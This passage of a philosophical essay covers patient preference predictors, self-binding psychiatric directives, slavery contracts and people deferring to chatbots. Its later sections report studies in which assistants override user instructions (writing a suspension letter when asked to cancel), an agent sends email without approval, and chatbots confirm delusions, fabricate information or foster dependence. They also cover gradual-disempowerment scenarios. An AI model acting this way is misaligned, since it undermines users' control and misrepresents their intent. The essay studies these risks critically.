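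Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from a broader test. They ran 19 experiments on members of an American survey panel and on twins built from extensive earlier data about them. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2. The detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at predicting how people would differ from one another, but little better at predicting each person's exact answers. Twins like these might be useful for market research, but Ruth needs to know how Martin differs from other men.

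### What could be wrong with a good prediction

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If Martin once wrote that he would never want to live on a ventilator, Ruth should read the message herself and see when he wrote it, to whom, and whether he was joking. A model trained on his messages loses that context. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will rely on patterns from the general population but may phrase its answer in his style, and Ruth may mistake the style for evidence of his wishes. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the relevant messages and shows them word for word.

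Earp and colleagues unintentionally support her. To show that their predictor could give useful reasons, they imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a man called John says he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in. The email itself would help John's family, and a search tool could have found it.

But her argument treats evidence as either relevant or not. Martin may never have mentioned ventilators, but he may have complained in hundreds of messages about needing lifts, turned down a cleaner and insisted on carrying his own bags. No single message would be worth showing to Ruth, but together they would suggest how much he minds being dependent. A model might pick up such a pattern. The twin studies suggest that doing so reliably is hard, but researchers can test whether a model can.

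It is also unclear what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen another. If he refused injections only because he was terrified of needles, his doctors should not withhold injected drugs once he is unconscious. That seems humane, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can check a prediction of Martin's choice by asking him while he is well. If they predict his deeper values and he disagrees, they have to decide whether he or the model is wrong.

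His choice may also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. This limits how reliably Ruth or any written statement can indicate his choice, as much as it limits the model.

Finally, even a perfectly calibrated prediction does not settle what to do. Suppose the model gives a probability $p$ that Martin would want the ventilator. Let $w$ be how bad it would be to withhold it if he would want it, and $t$ how bad it would be to use it if he wouldn't. Using it does less expected harm if

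$$p > \frac{t}{t + w}$$

The doctors should use the ventilator whenever $p$ is above 20% if withholding it wrongly is four times as bad as using it wrongly, but only when $p$ is above 80% if using it wrongly is four times as bad. A prediction of 70% can therefore support either decision, depending on how bad each mistake would be, which the prediction doesn't measure. Martin's surgeon faced the same difficulty with the figures from the cancer trial. Doctors can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by starting the ventilator for a fixed trial period, since they can switch it off later but can't reverse a death.

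### Should the predictor decide?

Suppose a future predictor correctly identifies what 85% of unconscious patients would want, while relatives do so for 68%. If accuracy were the only reason for asking relatives, doctors should use the predictor instead. Shalowitz and colleagues left open whether relying on relatives has other benefits. Martin might want Ruth to decide because he trusts her, or because she is the one who will look after him if he survives. If a patient would rather have his daughter decide, even though she is more likely to be wrong, doctors using the predictor should respect that preference.

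Relatives may also find it hard to go against a number. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues worry that Ruth would feel obliged to prove the model wrong before she could disagree with it. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves to doctors, and that disagreeing with the model might make Ruth notice that she is thinking of her own grief or the cost of care. They want the tool to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. That seems right for a patient who left no instructions. The model's data include things that Ruth has forgotten, but she can tell when the patient was joking or having a bad week. She can also explain her decision to the rest of the family, and a court can overrule her.

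A patient's own earlier statement is different from a relative's guess. Suppose Martin signed a directive refusing ventilation after a severe stroke, and the model, using messages from last month, estimates an 80% chance that he would now accept it. The estimate may now be better evidence of what he wants than the directive, but the directive is also a decision he had the right to make. A pollster who could predict Ruth's vote with 95% accuracy would still not be entitled to cast it for her. So if the directive clearly covers the situation, the doctors should follow it unless there is evidence that he withdrew it, such as a message saying he had changed his mind. In that case Ruth should see the message as well as the 80% estimate.

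*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write a directive, and that those who do often leave out the situation they end up in. If Martin's directive doesn't cover his situation, a prediction can help Ruth interpret what he wrote. A predictor could be even more useful while he was well. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project in Singapore now describes its tool as a "patient co-pilot" that shows people where their priorities conflict. Martin could correct its predictions and sign the result, which would make them his own decisions.

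He could go further and appoint the predictor as his stand-in. If he understood how often it was wrong and could cancel the arrangement while he was well, he would be delegating much as he would by saying "You choose", and Ruth would need a strong reason to override it. Someone would still have to check that the model had the right facts about his condition and take responsibility for acting on its prediction, because Martin could no longer do either.

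The case for giving a predictor more weight is strongest when a patient has nobody like Ruth. Six of the 15 people who trained the AI agent could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. If one of them arrived at a hospital unconscious, the decision would otherwise fall to a doctor or public guardian who had never met them. A prediction based on the patient's own words might then be a sensible starting point, which the doctor could reject if they gave a reason. But according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years after researchers first suggested one.

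## Ulysses contracts and selling oneself into slavery

Ruth's sister Nina, who runs the bakery, has bipolar disorder. In two manic episodes she stopped sleeping, refused treatment and borrowed heavily to open new branches. She is well now, and she wants a directive that tells her doctors to treat her early next time, even if she tells them not to. Martin wrote his directive for a time when he would be unable to speak, but Nina's would apply while she was objecting to it. She would be agreeing in advance to lose, for a while, the power to withdraw her agreement. Ruth also gave up that power when the plane's doors closed, but only for two hours, and she had no use for it during the flight, whereas Nina expects to want it back badly.

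### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him until the ship is out of danger. When he hears the song, he demands to be released, but they leave him tied up.

Hardly anyone thinks the sailors wronged Ulysses. Dworkin points out that Ulysses may claim to have changed his mind, but this was the kind of change he wanted to guard against. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, adds that the song had enchanted him, so his later order was not fully voluntary.

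Ulysses judged his own interests better an hour earlier, before he heard the singing, and he decided then what the sailors should do and when they should start and stop. The sailors are not better judges of his interests than he is, and with their ears plugged they can't tell how good the singing is.

### How a self-binding directive works

Psychiatrists call the document Nina wants a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke her agreement in the circumstances the directive covers. She and a member of her treatment team sign it.

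Few countries have laws on such directives, but the Netherlands has had one since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three European countries, sets out the Dutch requirements. Nina would have to be at least 16 and write the directive in consultation with the professional treating her, and an independent doctor would have to confirm that she had capacity. She would have to describe the circumstances in which she wanted compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum length and the conditions for ending it. If those circumstances arose and she refused, her doctors would still need legal authorisation, which can take more than four weeks, and by then she might have signed the leases on three new branches.

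A Dutch judge can normally authorise compulsory care only if a mental disorder is creating a risk of harm to the patient or others. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, the care must also be likely to work, proportionate and a last resort. A self-binding directive can set an earlier trigger, such as three nights with almost no sleep. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports one psychiatrist's account of a patient who had chosen criteria that he would meet before he reached the usual legal threshold.

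Under Dutch law, patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that doctors may override a refusal of psychiatric treatment if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. Nina can therefore bind herself to accept treatment more securely than she can bind her doctors not to treat her. This suggests that the law protects her health and other people's safety as well as respecting her wishes.

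### What people with bipolar disorder think

The best evidence comes from a 2017 survey of the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the responses. Of 932 respondents who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

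The researchers then studied the reasons 565 of these people gave. Supporters made up 82% of this group, and 89% of the supporters said illness distorted their thinking. One person who already had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me". About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 40% thought their judgement when unwell was still valid. One opponent enjoyed being manic and got a lot done in that state. This person considered severe depression far more destructive, but expected a psychiatrist to push for hospital treatment in both states.

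Many supporters knew what they were agreeing to, since doctors had detained 36% of them at least once. The figure for opponents was 25%, though the difference may be due to chance. The survey may still overstate support. Only 5.6% of the 20,134 people on the list, counting carers, completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea. Most respondents also had no such arrangement and had to imagine one.

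Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One patient said that staff could never step in without a directive, because they would have to wait until the patient became dangerous, which never happened. The policy expert said that simply having a directive kept some people in treatment voluntarily. Interviewees complained that staff sometimes could not find directives in a crisis or did not follow them. The researchers recruited the patients through clinicians, who may have invited the more satisfied ones. Few Dutch patients write a directive at all, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one.

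### Which self decides?

In March, Nina tells her doctors to treat her in June even if she objects. In June, she refuses treatment. Both instructions come from an adult and concern her own life, so it isn't obvious why the doctors should follow the first one.

When a person's earlier and later requests conflict, Feinberg suggests asking which is more voluntary and better reflects what the person is like over time. If someone asks a friend to wake him at five, the friend should ignore his sleepy protests. But if he extracts a promise from the friend while in a rage, and asks to cancel it once he is calm, the friend should listen to the later request. On this view, the doctors should follow Nina's March instruction because mania has impaired her judgement in June, not because the instruction came first.

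Most of the survey respondents also saw it this way. They described a clear change in their thinking when they became ill, and only six gave the risk of doctors acting too soon as a reason for doubt or opposition. But a directive does most good if it takes effect early, when Nina may still be able to understand and weigh her situation. If she refuses treatment then, Feinberg's test no longer clearly supports following the choice she made in March. Some writers would enforce a directive whether or not the patient still had capacity, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial proposal.

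Nina's experience is another reason to side with March. Mill thought that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably what will be best for her at some distant time. In the passage Dworkin quotes, Mill says we should presume in favour of her judgement only if it rests on actual experience, and not if she made it before the experience and can't reverse it "even after experience has condemned it". Nina has been manic twice and spent years paying off the debts, so she knows what she is deciding about. A newly diagnosed person who had never been in hospital would know much less.

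What Nina says in September also matters. If she is glad that the doctors ignored her in June, her view in June differs from her views before and after. One respondent reported coming out of episodes extraordinarily grateful to have survived. But later gratitude alone isn't enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines young people who choose to smoke, knowing that older people tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, stopping them would still be paternalism, even if they would one day be grateful. The case for treating Nina is stronger because she asked for the treatment beforehand. Her gratitude would also count for little if the treatment made everyone grateful, however badly it had gone.

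The dispute is harder to settle when neither self is ill. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her to revoke it. He may have become selfish, or he may have learned something about running estates, and the young man couldn't have known which. Ulysses knew what the song would do to him. An earlier self without that kind of knowledge has a much weaker claim to overrule a later one who can think just as clearly.

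### Mill on selling oneself

Nina would get her power to refuse back within weeks. In *On Liberty*, Mill considered someone who sells himself as a slave and never gets it back. He noted that in England and most other civilised countries such a contract would be void, and he approved. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The reason for not interfering with a person's voluntary choices is respect for his liberty. His choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least endurable to him, and he usually does best by pursuing his good in his own way.
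2. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his liberty after that one act.
3. From then on he stays because he has to, so his staying is no evidence that slavery is good for him.
4. The usual reason for non-interference therefore gives no support to holding him to the contract.

Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Dworkin thinks this is partly a play on words. He also objects that the third step is about the man's later obedience, when it should be about his decision to sign. His obedience is no evidence that slavery suits him, but his decision was free, and he may have been right to think that it served his interests. Mill needs a reason to discount that decision, and Dworkin thinks the main reason is that the man should be able to make choices in future. He draws from this a narrow principle that paternalism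 is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

Dworkin therefore accepts that refusing the contract is paternalistic, but thinks this kind of paternalism is justified. His principle may be too broad. Feinberg describes someone dragged, kicking and struggling, across the border from a police state into a liberal democracy. Being dragged there gives him far more options but still violates his autonomy. The principle also seems to require doctors to give a Jehovah's Witness blood against his will, since a dead man has no options. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, reports that the ethicist Richard Doerflinger used similar reasoning to argue against assisted suicide.

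Sneddon thinks all three writers have picked the wrong value, because freedom matters as a means to autonomy. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, which is making a particular choice for oneself, from deep autonomy, which is being a person who rules herself. He thinks others may sometimes limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy. Doctors who follow Nina's directive do this when they override one choice so that she can go on running her life. A man who sells himself into slavery makes the choice to sign, and by signing gives up control of his life. But Sneddon's view is still paternalistic if the man understands all this and thinks something else matters more.

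Another objection to Mill is that his argument would forbid every permanent commitment, including marriage, religious vows and sterilisation. Mill agreed that his reasoning went well beyond slavery, and thought that perhaps no contracts, except those about money, should be impossible to leave. But his argument is about which commitments the law should enforce, so people can still make permanent ones. A nun can promise to stay in her convent for life, though the police will not bring her back if she leaves. English courts may make a singer pay damages for walking out of a concert, but they won't order her to sing. Mill even tolerated Mormon polygamy, which he thought put women in chains, because the wives had entered it as voluntarily as other women entered marriage. His condition was that anyone dissatisfied could leave. Sterilisation falls outside the argument because it can be permanent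 without anyone enforcing it.

### Would enforcing the contract be wrong?

Feinberg thought a competent adult has the same authority over her own life as a sovereign state has over its territory, including the authority to give it up. If the Canadian Parliament voted unanimously to join the United States and other countries used threats to stop it, they would violate Canada's sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence. Similarly, he thought, if someone voluntarily chooses to become a slave and harms nobody else, stopping him to protect his future freedom violates his autonomy.

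Selling oneself into slavery isn't necessarily mad. Feinberg imagines a man who does it for ten million dollars, paid in advance to a sick widow's children or to medical research. Someone who wants to serve a master out of humility can obey without a contract, since a contract makes a difference only if the slave changes his mind.

Feinberg gave reasons for courts not to enforce a slavery contract that have nothing to do with protecting the slave from himself. A court that voids the contract only declines to provide a service, and the two people can still live as master and slave if they both want to. If courts did enforce it, the police would have to catch a slave who ran away and bring him back in irons, and prosecutors would have to charge anyone who hid him. Feinberg also thought that nobody can sell responsibility for his actions. If the slave kills a neighbour on the owner's orders,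 he is still guilty of murder, because the neighbour's right to live was never the slave's to sell.

These are good reasons, but they probably don't explain why most people find the contract so objectionable. Suppose a painless implant stopped the slave from leaving. The public would see no upsetting chases through the streets and the police would have nothing to do, but the slave would be worse off because he could no longer even run away. Many people would object more strongly to this version, which suggests that they are concerned about the slave himself.

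Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." Nozick thought that if a person's rights belong to him, he can give them up, and a state that forbids this treats him as partly its property. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), an introduction from a Canadian think tank, says Nozick's theory does not allow self-enslavement, because slavery is incompatible with inviolable rights. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote. Someone can have a right that others not take something without his permission and still be free to give that permission. Nozick's position is coherent, but it assumes that a person owns his future decisions as he owns a bicycle, and can hand over all of them at once without knowing what they will be.

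### The two agreements side by side

| | Nina's directive | Slavery contract |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks, up to a limit she sets | Life |
| Scope | Treatments she has named | Everything |
| Trigger | Signs of mania she has described | Signing |
| Outside review | An independent doctor checks her capacity, and treatment needs legal authorisation | None |
| Whose values | Nina's when she is well | The owner's |

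Changing only the last row would not make the slavery contract acceptable to most people. Even an owner who wanted only the slave's good, and was an excellent judge of it, would still dominate him.

Nina's directive would also be much worse if it let her psychiatrist decide when she was ill, what to do about it and when she was well again. Her release would then depend on persuading the person holding her, and he could treat her protests as symptoms, as Ruth's aunt might treat Ruth's. That would be a risk even if he was honest and usually right. A trigger such as three sleepless nights is cruder than his judgement, but a nurse or a judge can check it.

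### Decisions that cannot be undone

Irreversibility is not always bad. Ulysses would have drowned if he had been able to take back his order. The power to revoke a decision helps only someone who can use it well, as Nina can in March but perhaps not in June. People also make sensible decisions that last for life, such as donating a kidney. Dworkin's example is learning chess, which takes up some of a person's spare time and is hard to give up, but does not endanger his whole way of life. He thought rational people would want protection against decisions that were far-reaching and dangerous as well as irreversible. For suicide, he suggested an enforced waiting period so that a temporary depression could pass. Arneson reports that Feinberg similarly held that the greater and less reversible the harm a choice risked, the more fully voluntary it had to be.

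A kidney donor gives up one known thing on one day, and the surgeon has no further say over her life. A slave gives up decisions that nobody has thought of yet, to someone who may be different by the time they arise. Suppose a judge's decisions are worth $g$ a year to Nina while it serves her well, and cost her $c$ a year once it stops doing so. In any year there is a chance $p$ that it goes bad, and it never recovers. Over $n$ years, the number of good years she can expect is

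$$a = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (1-p)^t$$

If she can never dismiss the judge, her expected total is

$$ga - c(n - a)$$

If she can dismiss it after one bad year and go back to deciding for herself, her total is

$$ga - c\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)$$

Suppose that $g$ is 1, $c$ is 2 and $p$ is 3%. Over a single year, both arrangements are worth 0.91, so it makes no difference whether she can leave. An irrevocable arrangement lasting 27 years is still slightly better than having no judge, but one lasting 28 years or more is worse. Over 40 years, the irrevocable arrangement leaves her 11.7 worse off than having no judge, while the revocable one leaves her 21.4 better off. The figures are invented, but they show how the same judge can be a good choice for a year and a bad one for life. The same could be true of a ruler whom a country cannot remove.

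A judge that was mistaken from the start would do the same damage sooner. Nina might discover the mistake within months, but that wouldn't help her if she couldn't act on it. Even if the judge is right at the start and never changes, Nina will be in the position of Parfit's nobleman if her values change and it keeps serving the ones she had when she signed.

Her directive is irrevocable only during an episode. Between episodes she can compare what she expected with what happened, although the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed said such reviews happen too rarely. In September she could meet with Ruth and the psychiatrist to cross out the drug that made her hands shake and move the trigger to the second sleepless night, or she could revoke the directive entirely.

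## People who let a chatbot judge for them

Nina's directive takes effect after a set number of sleepless nights, and a doctor checked that she understood it before she signed. Control can also pass without a document or a decision to hand it over. Suppose Ruth starts using a chatbot in January to fix the spelling in a letter to her landlord. In March she asks it how to tell Omar that his set is too expensive, and she rewrites what it suggests. By summer she is asking it whether she has been unfair to Nina, and by autumn she is sending them both its messages unchanged. Each step saves her some trouble, and she could stop at any of them, but nobody ever decides that a chatbot should manage her relationship with her sister.

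### Following a chatbot's advice

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people act on this kind of advice and whether it helps them (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, chosen to represent the British population, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers also randomly varied whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it could see personal details about the participant. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants what they had done and how they were.

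Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

People who discussed a problem with a chatbot ended up no better off than people who discussed hobbies with one. They felt slightly worse right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, so this may reflect the kind of person who follows advice.

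The result is weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks. The trial compared getting advice with chatting about hobbies, not with working through the problem alone. Good advice can also make someone miserable for a few weeks, if it leads her to quit a bad job, for example. And many participants may have weighed the advice and agreed with it rather than deferring. Still, the argument for deference depends on the judge getting people more of what is good for them, and there was no measurable sign that the chatbot did this, even though people gave it considerable influence. The trial also relied on people's own reports, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, although these made up only 0.09% of the total.

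A single conversation can't show how a year of using a chatbot affects someone like Ruth. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of the participant's questionnaire answers, while others started afresh each day. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. So Ruth's opinion of a chatbot may shift just because she talks to it every day. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same survey five times.

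### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of people deferring to a chatbot in ordinary life is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks a chatbot to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it, her action doesn't express her values.

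The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. They say a doctor creates the same potential when she controls a patient's treatment and also explains his illness to him. Whether this harms him depends on whether she acts in what he considers his interests. Martin's "You choose" would therefore score fairly high, although there was nothing wrong with it.

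Claude models rated conversations from one week in December 2025 on a scale from none to severe.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

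(The study puts the first rate at 0.076% and all three between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. The third figure comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the second from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.)

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily with severe reality distortion potential. Severe action distortion potential is less common, but the order probably reverses when moderate cases are included, since the researchers analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential and only 7,200 with reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40%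 of all use.

These users typically arrived with a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. Few seem to have been misled by something the chatbot made up. In the action cases, users asked what to say, received a complete script, and often came back for the next one. Some severely dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message the chatbot had written and then complaining that "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, they had adopted a distorted belief, and most still held it when the conversation ended. Regret is therefore an unreliable sign that someone has been misled, because the people most seriously misled often don't feel any.

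### Why users liked these conversations

To study trends over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the increase took months. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the chatbot may have made fewer obvious mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them.

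For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

One explanation is that a rating reflects how someone feels at the time, not what happens later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a strong desire to defer. Laboratory experiments found that some people pay to keep decisions and others are glad to lose them, and a chatbot that answers every question at any hour may attract the second group. Either way, a company that trained its chatbot to earn thumbs up could reward it for taking over. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.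 When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit disempowering behavior, disempowering replies did not become much more or less common.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells Claude. Its models did the rating, and the lead author, who worked there, designed and ran all the analysis. Two researchers from outside the company supervised the project. The findings about ratings and the upward trend are unflattering to the company, which is some reassurance. In its post about the study, Anthropic says the vast majority of Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful, but the study did not set out to measure that. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Who's in Charge?* as a poster, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the conversations are private. They can still apply the method to other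 chatbots because the researchers published their prompts.

The model's ratings are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe would count as a success by this measure. Even a small error rate matters when severe cases are rare. If 1 conversation in 1,300 is severe and the model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, more than half of the flagged conversations are false alarms. In some conversations flagged because users supposedly treated the chatbot as their master, the users had told the chatbot to call *them* master.

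The study could also have missed a lot because it examined each conversation separately. Ruth's year with her chatbot would appear in the data as several hundred unrelated chats, most of them harmless.

### What people hand over when someone asks them

When asked directly, most people set clear limits on what they would let an AI do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, with each person judging nine. It divides delegation into four questions: who carries out the task, how closely person and machine work together, who leads, and who has the final say. People were most willing to delegate messages and travel, and least willing to delegate matters involving their health or profession. Many would let an agent do most of the work as long as they could oversee it or make the final decision. People who had already used AI for a task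 wanted more of it automated, which could reflect satisfaction or habit.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when considering whom to consult on a new task, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. For advice on a dilemma, they most often chose an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. At least in an experiment, many people don't want an adviser that flatters them.

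People also notice when an agent visibly oversteps. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.1 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65 out of 5). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the answer. Some students were unhappy even when the agent had done the task well, because it had acted without showing them what it was about to do. The researchers call this delegation regret. In the email task, the students had authorised the agent to draft and send an email but had not approved the one it sent. The study was small and used a test account and invented documents, so real emails might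 have upset them more.

Ruth never gets such a jolt from her chatbot. Nothing goes out until she presses "send", so she keeps the final say. But she no longer leads the decisions, much as Omar gained real authority over the set budget while she went on signing it.

Having the final say can also do little to protect a user. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that put their picture of a user from earlier exchanges ahead of what she asks for now. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant was told to cancel something but wrote a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of the people who got this letter sent it, including 11 who said that they still meant to cancel. The others may have had second thoughts, or accepted the suspension because the letter was already written. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people sent anything, but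 the letters they sent followed the instruction. Open resistance is more annoying, but it lets the user know that she and the assistant disagree.

### Delegation and drift

Martin decided to let the surgeon choose, knew that his decision covered only one treatment, and could have changed his mind. Ruth gave up control gradually, without ever deciding to, which might be called drift. She never set a limit on the chatbot's role, so she can't say where it ends. To take the job back, she would need to be able to write a difficult message to her sister herself, and she hasn't tried for months.

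Drift is often harmless. Few people decided to stop memorising phone numbers, for example. Sharma and colleagues don't count a sailor as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. In their view, a lost skill matters only if someone needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on those values.

That is reasonable, but their definition is based on outcomes and leaves out capacities. If a chatbot always did exactly what Ruth's values required, she would not count as disempowered, even if she could no longer cope without it and so could not really take the decisions back.

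Evidence that people lose skills to AI is still thin, but some of it is troubling. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom these doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also cites research in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Nobody seems to have measured whether relying on AI makes people worse at personal tasks such as apologising to a relative.

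Relying on a chatbot can weaken a person's own skill, which strengthens the case for continuing to rely on it. Suppose Ruth would handle 60 out of 100 difficult messages well and the chatbot would handle 70, so deferring gains her 10. Suppose too that she handles five fewer well for every year without practice. After four years she is down to 40, and the gain from deferring has risen to 30 although the chatbot is no better than before. If an update then makes the chatbot worse, so that it handles only 50 well, she is right to keep using it because she would now do worse alone. With her original skill she would have stopped using it and got better results. The figures are invented, but the same thing could happen with any skill that fades without use.

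### Do small consents add up?

Ruth agreed to each of the chatbot's messages when she sent it, but that doesn't mean she agreed to the whole arrangement. If a friend asked to sleep on her sofa for one more night, and asked again on each of the next 200 nights, she could say yes every time without ever agreeing to let him move in.

By the 200th night, though, she has almost certainly noticed the pattern, and if she could easily ask him to leave but doesn't, her silence begins to look like agreement. So a series of small consents can amount to consent to the whole if she has noticed what they add up to and can stop without too much difficulty. Hume's man knew he was on a ship but could not get off. Ruth may not notice the pattern in her use of a chatbot until her own skill has faded and stopping has become hard.

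Many of the best things in life come about in small steps, so not everything needs a formal decision. People slide into friendships and careers without ever making an overall decision, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their lives. But friends and colleagues usually notice when someone has changed and say so, and a career tends to build skills.

Ruth can also correct the omission. She could read through last month's messages, decide which kinds she wants to write herself, and write those for a few weeks to find out whether she still can. If she then goes back to the chatbot for the rest, she has delegated them. The review would be much less useful if she asked the chatbot whether she was relying on it too much and accepted its answer.

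### Gradual disempowerment

None of this is loss of control in the official sense. The *International AI Safety Report* 2026, which a group of experts wrote for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. Ruth can close the app, and even if she couldn't bring herself to, Anthropic or OpenAI would still control the chatbot. This definition is much narrower than the everyday idea of losing control of one's own affairs, which can happen even when someone else has that control. The 2025 edition, however, also described a passive kind of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing the systems because they are too fast or complicated to follow, or because people trust them.

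*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how something similar could happen to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to respond to what they want. Each employer who replaces staff may be acting sensibly, and one who refuses may lose out to rivals. Human influence could therefore shrink gradually, without any machine seizing power or anyone choosing the result.

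Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, add a stage before this one, in which teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce no longer reflects their human members' values. Sharma and colleagues also note that societies could lose influence in this way even if each person still sees the world accurately and acts on her own values.

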